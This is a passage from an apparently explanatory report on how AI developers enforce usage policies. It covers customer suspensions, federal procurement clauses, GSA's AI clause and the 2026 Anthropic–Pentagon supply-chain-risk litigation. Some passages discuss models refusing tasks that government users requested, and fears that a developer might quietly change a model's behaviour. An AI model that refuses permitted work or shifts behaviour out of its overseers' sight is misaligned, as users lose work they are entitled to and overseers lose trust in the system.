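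Microsoft kept the rest of its business with Israel, including its cybersecurity work. Albergotti (2025) argued in *Microsoft’s decision to cut cloud access to IDF a double-edged sword* that this compromise satisfied nobody and could hurt the company later. The general manager of Microsoft Israel and several senior governance staff left, and Microsoft put the subsidiary under its French management. Microsoft closed the investigation in June 2026 with its findings unchanged. The Decoder notes that the company introduced new human rights checks but that nobody examined what the military had stored.

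An AI developer in Microsoft's position might have less evidence of a breach. A huge archive of phone calls shows up in the storage bill, but an insurer that stops reviewing claim refusals may send as many requests as before. The developer would be more likely to learn that the reviews had stopped from a former adjuster or a policyholder's lawyer.

### The rest of the enforcement record

Klyman's survey is a useful record of what 30 developers, 19 of them American, prohibited in April 2024. He counted the kinds of forbidden use listed in each developer's policy. Anthropic's policy had the most, 69, followed by Cohere's and OpenAI's with 46 each. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models in the United Arab Emirates, listed only six.

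Disinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 of the policies, while weapons and surveillance appeared in just seven. These counts understate what the policies covered, because Klyman recorded only explicit mentions and all 30 developers also had a general ban on illegal content. Developers that released their models' weights named an average of 24.5 forbidden uses, compared with 20 for those that did not. One of Klyman's explanations is that a developer gives up little by publishing a long list if it can't enforce the list anyway.

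Public information about enforcement is limited. In a 2024 index of 14 developers, ten disclosed some general information about how they enforced their policies, eight said whether users could appeal, and seven said whether they gave reasons for their decisions. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Anthropic has since published totals of banned accounts, but these don't show how it treats large companies.

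Developers had little legal reason to do more. Klyman noted that neither the EU's AI Act nor the voluntary commitments American companies had made to the White House required them to enforce their policies. China's 2023 rules on generative AI did require providers to act against illegal use by warning users, limiting functions or ending the service.

Most publicly known cases of AI companies cutting off corporate customers have concerned competition. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a coding-software company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Anthropic did not accuse Windsurf of breaking a rule, and Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice.

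Two months later, according to *Wired*, Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself after learning that OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code. Anthropic said this broke its ban on using its services to build competing products. It offered to keep access open for safety tests and model comparisons. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was normal in the industry. Anthropic was willing to act against a very large company, but it was protecting its own business and risked little by losing a competitor as a customer.

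Smaller customers have less chance to argue. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended a company with more than 60 accounts, apparently because an automated system made a mistake. Tom's Hardware reported that the company received no explanation and could appeal only through an online form. The company complained publicly on X, and Anthropic later restored its access. The insurer, which pays $1 million a month, would expect a phone call before being suspended. Such a call makes a wrongful suspension less likely, but it also gives the insurer time to argue while the refusals continue.

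## Special rules when the deployer is a government

If a federal benefits agency had signed the insurer's contract and its software also refused small claims without review, the agency would be in a stronger position than the insurer. Federal rules delete some of the developer's terms and block most later changes to the rest. If the agency breaks one of the remaining terms, the developer usually has to keep supplying the model while the two sides argue about money.

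### Five ways to buy a model

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's general rulebook for contracts. In Washington Technology, Tillipman sets out the five most common ways in which agencies get AI, and each treats the vendor's usage policy differently:

- Agencies most often buy AI as ordinary commercial software, under Part 12 of the FAR. They take it on the terms the vendor offers everyone else, including the usage policy. The vendor can agree to broader rights but doesn't have to, and often wants more money for them.
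- An upgrade to software the agency already licenses usually keeps the supplier's standard terms.
- An agency that orders from GSA's schedule of pre-negotiated contracts inherits whatever GSA accepted. If that includes the usage policy, the agency generally can't override it.
- Negotiated procurement under Part 15 of the FAR gives an agency the most freedom to write its own rules on use. It is also slow, so agencies tend to avoid it for AI.
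- Other transactions lie outside the FAR, and the two sides negotiate every term. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements of this kind from the Defense Department in 2025, on the same scale as Anthropic's.

The usage policy is therefore the starting point for most purchases. Tillipman argues that a vendor may properly restrict the government, since contractors do so "all the time". An office that orders from the schedule may have less say over the policy than the insurer, whose lawyers could negotiate each line of the order form.

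### When an unread licence binds an agency

Only an official with actual authority to do so, normally a contracting officer, can bind the United States to a contract. In *Federal Crop Insurance v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded that authority. If an analyst at the benefits agency clicks "I agree" on the developer's terms, the click doesn't bind the agency, however senior the analyst seemed.

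But if a contracting officer buys software without asking about its licence, the agency may still have to follow that licence. In *CiyaSoft Corporation* (2018), the Army had bought translation software under a contract that did not set out the licence terms. CiyaSoft included the terms in the box and displayed them during installation, and later accused the Army of breaking them. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, a tribunal for disputes over military contracts, held that such terms can bind the government even if the contracting officer neither saw nor negotiated them. The vendor must customarily give the same terms to other customers, and the terms must not conflict with federal law. Procurement policy favoured buying commercial software on customary terms, so the board expected the officer to ask what those terms were.

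A usage policy that a developer applies to all its business customers should pass this test, but a special rule that it wrote for one agency and showed only on an installation screen would not. *CiyaSoft* also concerned terms that arrived with the product, so it doesn't help a developer that publishes a new version of its policy a year later.

### How GSA rewrites a vendor's terms

GSA requires its contracting officers to include a clause on "commercial supplier agreements" (a vendor's standard terms) in contracts for commercial products and services. The clause also covers orders that other agencies place from the schedule. Its current text is in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), a memorandum from GSA's senior procurement executive.

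The clause makes the vendor's agreement part of the government's contract and confirms that it binds the agency as end user. It then removes or replaces terms that GSA considers unacceptable:

- Federal law governs the contract, so a developer's choice of California law has no effect.
- A promise to cover the vendor's future losses is unenforceable if it would violate the Anti-Deficiency Act, which forbids officials to commit money that Congress hasn't provided. A customer's duty to defend the developer against third-party claims would fail if it were open-ended.
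- The vendor can't insist on binding arbitration unless agency guidance specifically authorises it.
- If the agreement lets the vendor audit the agency's compliance, the vendor pays for the audit. The agency owes nothing for any violation the vendor finds until the resulting dispute is over.

For usage policies, the most important part of the clause covers terms that the vendor revises after the government awards the contract. The vendor may make a change alone only if it isn't material. A change is material if it alters the government's rights or obligations, raises the government's prices, lowers the overall level of service, or limits another right that the contract gives the government. A material change requires an amendment signed by both sides (a bilateral modification). If the vendor alone revises a term in a way that conflicts with a material term of the contract, the government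 has not consented to the revision and the vendor can't enforce it.

A requirement to review every refusal would give the benefits agency a new obligation, so the November policy would not bind it without a signed amendment. This would be true even though the contract adopts the policy "as updated from time to time" and the agency read the notice and kept using the model, because GSA's clause prevails over anything inconsistent in the vendor's agreement. For the same reason, the statement in Anthropic's agency terms that policy updates are not material probably has no effect on an update that forbids something the old version allowed.

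The developer could still relax a rule, or publish a clarification that doesn't change the rules. It could also offer the agency a discount for signing the amendment, or make the new policy a condition of accepting another contract.

The Trump administration ordered a rewrite of the procurement rules in April 2025, and GSA's version of this clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. The rewrite kept the rule on revised terms word for word from the previous text, *552.212-4*. When GSA added the requirement for a signed modification in 2018, it explained that vendors' material changes would otherwise not be enforceable against the government.

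The rewrite renumbered the order of precedence, moving licence agreements from fourth (Federal Register, 2018) to third. The list of supplies and services that the agency is buying still comes first, and the technical specification comes last. A benefits agency that wants to refuse claims without review should therefore say so in the list, because the usage policy in force at award would override a term that appears only in the specification.

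GSA also has a companion clause, meant for purchases outside the commercial rules, under which a change to the government's rights or obligations is material only if it is significant. Contracting officers must include this clause in commercial contracts too, so one contract can contain both definitions. A developer's lawyers would cite the looser definition, but the stricter one probably prevails in a commercial purchase because the order of precedence expressly ranks the paragraph containing it above the vendor's agreement.

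### Why the developer's remedies are weaker

Suppose the policy already required human review when the benefits agency signed, so the agency's unreviewed refusals are a breach. Against the insurer, the developer's best means of enforcement was its control of the account. GSA's clause removes most of that control. The vendor can't revoke or suspend the government's rights "except as allowed by this contract", and if it believes the agency is in breach, it must pursue a legal claim "while continuing performance".

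The developer could argue that the exception covers a right to suspend in its own terms, since those terms are part of "this contract". But the duty to keep performing during a dispute would largely defeat that argument if the developer suspended the agency merely for breaking the usage policy. The argument has a better chance with a narrower right that GSA has approved, such as the right to suspend for a "Security Emergency" in OpenAI's April 2026 agreement. Courts have occasionally excused contractors that stopped work after a serious breach by the government, but a developer that wrongly expected to be excused could lose the contract and have to pay the agency's extra cost of buying elsewhere.

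Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, describes enforcement against the government as mainly reactive, with money as the usual remedy. Under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978, the developer must first submit its claim to the agency's own contracting officer, and certify it if it exceeds $100,000. The officer normally has 60 days to decide a smaller claim, but can set a later, reasonable deadline for a larger one. The developer can then appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within twelve months.

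If the developer claimed $200,000 for its investigation on 1 February 2027 and the officer refused on 2 April, the developer would have until 1 July to appeal to the board. The board could easily still be deciding when the contract ends on 31 December. Throughout, the agency could keep refusing claims that nobody had read, and the developer would have to keep supplying the recommendations.

A developer that sells through a reseller may be unable to use this procedure, because the reseller is the contractor. *Avue Technologies v. HHS* (2024) slightly reduced this obstacle. The Food and Drug Administration had subscribed to Avue's personnel software by placing an order with the reseller Carahsoft, whose GSA schedule contract incorporated Avue's licence. Avue itself brought a claim that the agency had breached the licence. The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals dismissed the claim for lack of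 jurisdiction, reasoning that Avue had no procurement contract with the government. The Federal Circuit vacated the dismissal, holding that a non-frivolous allegation of such a contract was enough for the board to hear the case. It did not decide whether Avue actually had one.

*Avue* suggests that a board would at least have to consider a claim by Anthropic or OpenAI under their terms for agencies that order through Carahsoft. The developer could still lose if the board decided that only Carahsoft had a procurement contract. A careful developer would require the reseller to bring claims on its behalf.

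The government can also end most contracts for its own convenience, without claiming that the vendor did anything wrong. In a commercial purchase, it pays for the work done so far and for reasonable costs caused by the termination, but not for the profit the vendor expected from the remaining work. If the benefits agency tired of the developer's complaints and terminated the contract on 31 December 2026, the developer would lose $12 million in future fees. A vendor can challenge a termination made in bad faith, but courts presume that officials act in good faith and require strong evidence otherwise.

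A developer is very unlikely to get an injunction against the government. GSA's clause allows one only where a statute explicitly provides for it. Even without the clause, the Court of Federal Claims mostly awards money in contract cases, and other federal courts generally refuse to hear a contract claim against the United States that asks for a court order. The developer can more realistically ask a court to interpret the contract. In *Alliant Techsystems v. United States* (1999), the Federal Circuit confirmed that the Court of Federal Claims can decide what a contract requires even when the contractor isn't asking for money. A ruling that the policy requires human review would embarrass the agency and strengthen any later claim, though the court may decline to hear such a case.

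Copyright does not fill the gap, because a federal statute lets copyright owners recover compensation when the government infringes their work, but not stop the use. In a case decided in 2021, the German software company Bitmanagement showed that the Navy had broken a condition of its licence by failing to track how many people used a program it had installed on hundreds of thousands of computers. The company eventually won $154,400, a small fraction of what it had asked for.

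None of these rules apply automatically to other transactions. According to Tillipman, the Defense Department's guide confirms that the Contract Disputes Act doesn't cover them. The two sides can copy the Act's procedure into their agreement or write terms that are better for the vendor, such as a right to suspend the service or a quick decision by a neutral expert. If the agreement doesn't say how to resolve disputes, the vendor may first have to persuade a court that it has jurisdiction. An other transaction can therefore be the best or the riskiest option for a developer that wants to enforce its policy, depending on how well it negotiates.

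In Britain, too, the government's G-Cloud contracts for online services have ranked a supplier's own terms below the government's framework agreement and the customer's contract. Under section 21 of the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, English courts can't grant an injunction against central government in an ordinary contract claim. They can declare the parties' rights instead, and departments normally comply.

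### GSA's attempt to require any lawful use

In March 2026 GSA proposed going much further for AI. Its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contractors to grant an irrevocable licence to use their AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies". The Pentagon had ordered similar any-lawful-use language for its own AI contracts in January.

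The draft would have counted as part of the list of supplies and services, which comes first in the order of precedence, so it would have overridden a usage policy even if the agency had accepted that policy at signing. The benefits agency could then have refused claims without review as long as no law forbade it. GSA did not define "discretionary policies", and many rules would fall somewhere between a filter that blocks child abuse images, which mostly enforces the law, and a ban on unreviewed benefit decisions, which is largely the developer's choice.

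GSA specified that the ban on refusals did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer would have had to switch off a separate filter that enforced its usage policy, but could have kept a model trained to refuse the same request. That would have given developers a reason to train their restrictions into the model, where they are harder to adjust for one customer.

The draft also restricted monitoring. Under "eyes off" rules, the vendor's staff could read the government's data only where strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. Developers would have struggled to justify searching an agency's prompts for breaches of their policies on those grounds. However, the draft let an agency and a vendor revise the licence terms for a particular order, so an agency could still have accepted limits on use.

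Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) noted that GSA had released the draft through its routine schedule updates, with little time for comment, instead of through formal rulemaking. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* read the draft as overriding vendors' safety policies. It also drew attention to contractors that depend on a developer's non-negotiable click-through terms. The draft would have made them responsible for the developer's compliance with a promise the developer had never made. ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, conceded in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) that "any lawful use" may sound reasonable, but expressed "grave concerns" about the licence.

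In June, GSA issued a revised draft that narrowed the government's licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order, and to the model's commercially available features (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for further changes, including to the duties that prime contractors would have to pass on to developers of open-weight models. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

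GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its regulations for a group of contracts before completing formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) compares the final text with the June draft and lists no return to the any-lawful-purpose licence among the changes. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October and remains policy until GSA rescinds it or makes it a permanent regulation. GSA planned to add it to the schedule in November.

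The final clause still overrides conflicting vendor policies, terms of service and click-through agreements, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Because the licence is tied to the scope of work, the agency's description of the job can affect whether a usage policy applies. If the benefits agency's order covers "deciding small claims without human review", the agency can argue that a ban on unreviewed refusals conflicts with its licence and is therefore overridden. An order for software that "assists staff in processing claims" creates no such conflict, so the usage policy in force at award would still apply. Developers should therefore read an agency's description of the work as closely as they read the clause.

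Several other parts of the final clause affect enforcement:

- The government can suspend its use of a model at any time. The June draft had allowed this only until the vendor fixed a performance problem.
- A vendor has seven days to report a material change that significantly weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance. A new filter that blocks legitimate work could count as degraded performance, so a developer that tightens its controls may have to report that too.
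- The clause defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how it works or what it is doing in private. The definition seems to extend data protection to many of the logs a developer would use to look for breaches.

*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) collects reactions to the final text. The title quotes Tillipman's response to GSA's removal of most of its language on "unbiased AI principles", which would have required politically neutral models. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the clause a significant improvement. But it still requires reasonable efforts to make models accurate and objective, and Anex-Ries warned that an official could use this requirement "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor". The government also reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne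 McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that nobody knows what it means by that term.

GSA has also resumed business with Anthropic, which it had removed from the schedule earlier in the year. Wilkinson reported on 27 October that agencies would get 40 percent off Claude model usage, with no minimum purchase (*GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026).

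### Who should decide which lawful uses to allow

The government argues for an any-lawful-use term partly on grounds of accountability. Congress and the courts limit what a federal agency may do, and voters can remove a government that abuses its powers, but nobody elects the people who write a developer's usage policy. In Washington Technology, Tillipman describes the government's view that a vendor insisting on its own exceptions is deciding which lawful uses are off-limits.

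Agencies also have practical reasons. A benefits office can't plan its work around a tool that may suddenly stop handling part of its caseload, and the military worries that a vendor could disable a model during an operation. An agency with four suppliers might have to train its staff on four sets of rules. An agency whose work is secret may be unable to tell a vendor enough to get an exception.

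Vendors can answer that the government has long bought commercial products with restrictions and can buy from someone else. They can also object that a "lawful" use limit restrains an agency less than it seems to, because the agency makes the first judgment about what the law allows. Tillipman notes that a contractor who disagrees may not get a ruling until months or years later, long after the contested use. The law may also fail to address a danger that the developer knows about, such as a model's tendency to reject valid claims written in poor English.

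The practical arguments mostly concern sudden changes and suspensions, which GSA's older clause already largely prevents. The March draft would also have freed agencies from restrictions they had seen before signing and could have rejected. Only the accountability argument really supports freeing them from those restrictions, and it is less convincing when the agency interprets the law and the developer has no quick way to challenge its interpretation. Tillipman would rather have Congress and the courts decide such questions than leave them to contracts.

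## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the customer demanded the change in usage policy, rather than resisting a change by the developer as in the insurer's case. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop the two prohibitions in its special usage policy, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Contract law allowed Anthropic to refuse. The department then used powers that no private customer has. The lawsuits that followed concern free speech, due process and government purchasing statutes. Neither side sued the other for breaking the usage policy, so the rulings don't decide whether such a policy binds a government.

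### From a negotiation to a general order

The restrictions had not been a problem for the department before. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the restrictions were in force. In June 2025, the department and GSA also approved Claude for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information.

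When the department demanded the right to all lawful uses that autumn, Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language about those two.

Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

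On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. He also called for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. After that, Michael could hardly agree to keep the two prohibitions unless Hegseth made an exception, but the two sides kept exchanging drafts.

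The dispute was also becoming public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and newspapers used unnamed sources to report both sides' positions. News outlets also reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael cited an episode like this as a reason to doubt that Claude would keep working when the military needed it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested the episode reflected a misunderstanding.

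### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Hegseth warned that the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

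The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them ahead of other customers' orders. It is doubtful whether the government could use this power to remove a usage policy. Under the regulations, a company can normally reject such an order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that the two prohibitions were among those terms. However, the same regulations let the government direct a company to accept the order anyway. No court has had to decide the point, because the department never carried out its threat to use the Act. If the department had used it successfully, it would have rewritten Anthropic's terms without needing a modification clause.

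On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the department the access it wanted, saying Anthropic could not do so "in good conscience". He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, though Anthropic would have to keep serving the department for up to six months.

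Read literally, the order to contractors barred a company selling boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that they also told the California court that one of the formal designations that followed left contractors free to use Claude for work unrelated to the department, and even as a general tool for writing software for its systems.

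By then, more than a hundred corporate customers had responded to the announcement by contacting Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the $200 million ceiling on its agreement with the department.

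### Two statutes and two courts

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Each lets the department exclude such a supplier from its contracts and from subcontracts for its work, but they define the risk differently.

The older statute, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, covers national security systems. It describes the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers a wider range of information technology. It uses "any person" instead of "an adversary" and "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert".

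Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because the 2018 act requires challenges under it to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It filed both on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation.

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Claude from its systems, while Lin's order stopped civilian agencies from carrying out the president's ban.

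### The California ruling: retaliation for speech

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, without a trial. The central finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it.

Under the test Lin applied, Anthropic first had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have acted in the same way without them. It argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would have been enough. Lin rejected that argument on several grounds:

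- The two prohibitions had been in place for two years, during which officials praised Claude and recorded no concern about supply chain risk.
- The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Michael. In it, Michael explained the rise from a "potentially manageable" negotiation to a national security threat partly by Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- The government told the court it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. In that case, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the clause.
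- On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Later events also made it hard to believe that the government saw Anthropic as a saboteur. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was already deploying it. The Defense Production Act threat also cast doubt on the saboteur claim, because it treated Claude as essential to national security.

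Lin also found that the government violated due process by blacklisting Anthropic without first giving it a chance to respond. A response might have made a difference, because undisputed evidence contradicted Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. According to that evidence, a deployed model doesn't change and Anthropic can't access it. To replace it, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before the department approves it.

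The designation also failed under section 3252 itself. Lin read the statute as directed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, but Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures, and nothing in the record showed that he had done so. The department's regulation called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the department used one by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

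Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. She called the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". She also rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. If the department had quietly switched suppliers because it disliked the two prohibitions, Anthropic would probably have had no case.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling: a refused contract term

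In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began with the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and that its restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The argument over the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

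Katsas held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under the statute without any bad motive. In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, he accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had pointed out that it had no back door or remote switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The majority also let Hegseth make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude to find a milder measure.

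Both judges had signalled this view at the May hearing. Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

On due process, the majority accepted that the department's need to move quickly justified giving notice afterwards. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, and Hegseth considered the company's response before refusing on 3 June to change his mind. Any mistake about advance notice under the statute was therefore harmless.

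The majority agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning, which rests on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, but the department still awarded it the July 2025 agreement and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. The department acted only after Anthropic's final refusal. Hegseth's post denounced the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" but also repeated the demand for access for every lawful purpose. Katsas concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual".

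Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, because the words around it include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress did not mean to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. Since she thought the statute didn't authorise the exclusion, she did not decide the free speech claim.

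Henderson's reading fits a usage policy better. The two prohibitions were promises about how a customer would use the model. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, and they didn't change what the model could do. Training does change what a model can do, but every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. On the majority's reading, the department could exclude a developer that had agreed to any lawful use of its model, because the model still refused some tasks.

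The department replies that Anthropic had announced which lawful uses it opposed, and might build those objections into the next version without telling anyone. That worry is reasonable, and testing can't remove it entirely, because nobody can test a model on every request it might receive. But the department decides when to install a new version, so it could keep the old one while it looked for another supplier.

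Lawfare published a similar objection to the government's use of section 3252. It argued that the same reasoning would let the department designate almost any software supplier over an ordinary contract dispute, because outside vendors also maintain and update cloud storage and collaboration software. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, criticised the September ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what counts as a risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

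### Where the rulings conflict, and the appeals

The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of section 3252, so the two interpretations are compatible. The findings about motive are much harder to reconcile, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same failed negotiation. One court found that he had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the other found that he had reacted to its refusal of a contract term.

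The rulings differ partly because the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion, while Lin required the government to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. The courts also examined different measures. Lin considered a government-wide ban and a boycott by every military contractor, as well as the designation.

The timeline is good evidence that the department stopped wanting Anthropic as a supplier because of the contract term, since the department had tolerated the company's opinions for years and acted within a day of the final refusal. But the timeline doesn't explain why the government tried to cut Anthropic off from companies that had nothing to do with the Pentagon's use of Claude. Lin's evidence of retaliation is more convincing on that question.

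On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, contends that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's statements show that lawmakers had different threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

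In April, the government appealed Lin's temporary order. At both sides' request, the Ninth Circuit put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In the meantime, Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain remains in force, but GSA has resumed selling Claude to other agencies.

### Who should decide which military uses are acceptable

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Democratic accountability is a better argument, and it applies more strongly to the armed forces than to a benefits agency, because soldiers who break the law can face a court martial.

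Restrictions that look clear in a contract can also be unclear in the field. A ship's defences may have to shoot down a missile before a person can approve the shot, and a drone may lose its radio link after an operator has chosen the target. People could disagree about whether either case counts as lethal autonomous warfare. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any other part in operational decisions, but a commander under attack could not wait for that call.

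Anthropic can answer that it was only deciding what to sell, and that it knows more than any customer about how Claude fails. Similarly, an engineering firm can certify a crane for ten tonnes and refuse to certify it for twenty without taking over the building site.

Existing law also leaves the department a lot of room on both subjects. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The department can also amend the directive on its own. Federal agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without the warrant they would generally need to demand it from a phone company. With AI, an agency could combine such purchases into detailed records on millions of people before Congress or the courts had considered whether to allow it.

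The crane comparison supports the restriction on weapons better than the one on surveillance. The objection to weapons use rests on reliability, which a developer can measure, and it would weaken as Anthropic's models improved. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance is mostly a view about what a democracy should permit. It has no special authority on that subject, though it has as much right as any other company to refuse to take part.

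Neither court denied that right, and neither required the Pentagon to buy on Anthropic's terms. They disagreed about what the government may do to a company that refuses to drop a restriction. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, such a company can lose both its own Pentagon contract and its work for the Pentagon's other contractors, which makes refusing much more expensive.

### The agreement OpenAI signed instead

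OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. It claimed to share Anthropic's two limits and added a third, against using its models for high-stakes automated decisions. However, the extract it published lets the department use its models "for all lawful purposes", the phrase that Anthropic had refused.

Most of the limits in the extract refer to existing rules. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, but this limit does not apply where none of them requires it. Intelligence work involving private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and other listed authorities, all of which already bound the department.

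The first version left open whether the department could use the models to analyse personal data it had bought, since such purchases may be lawful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the hurried announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March the company published additional wording that prohibits the department from intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services unless the agreement was modified further.

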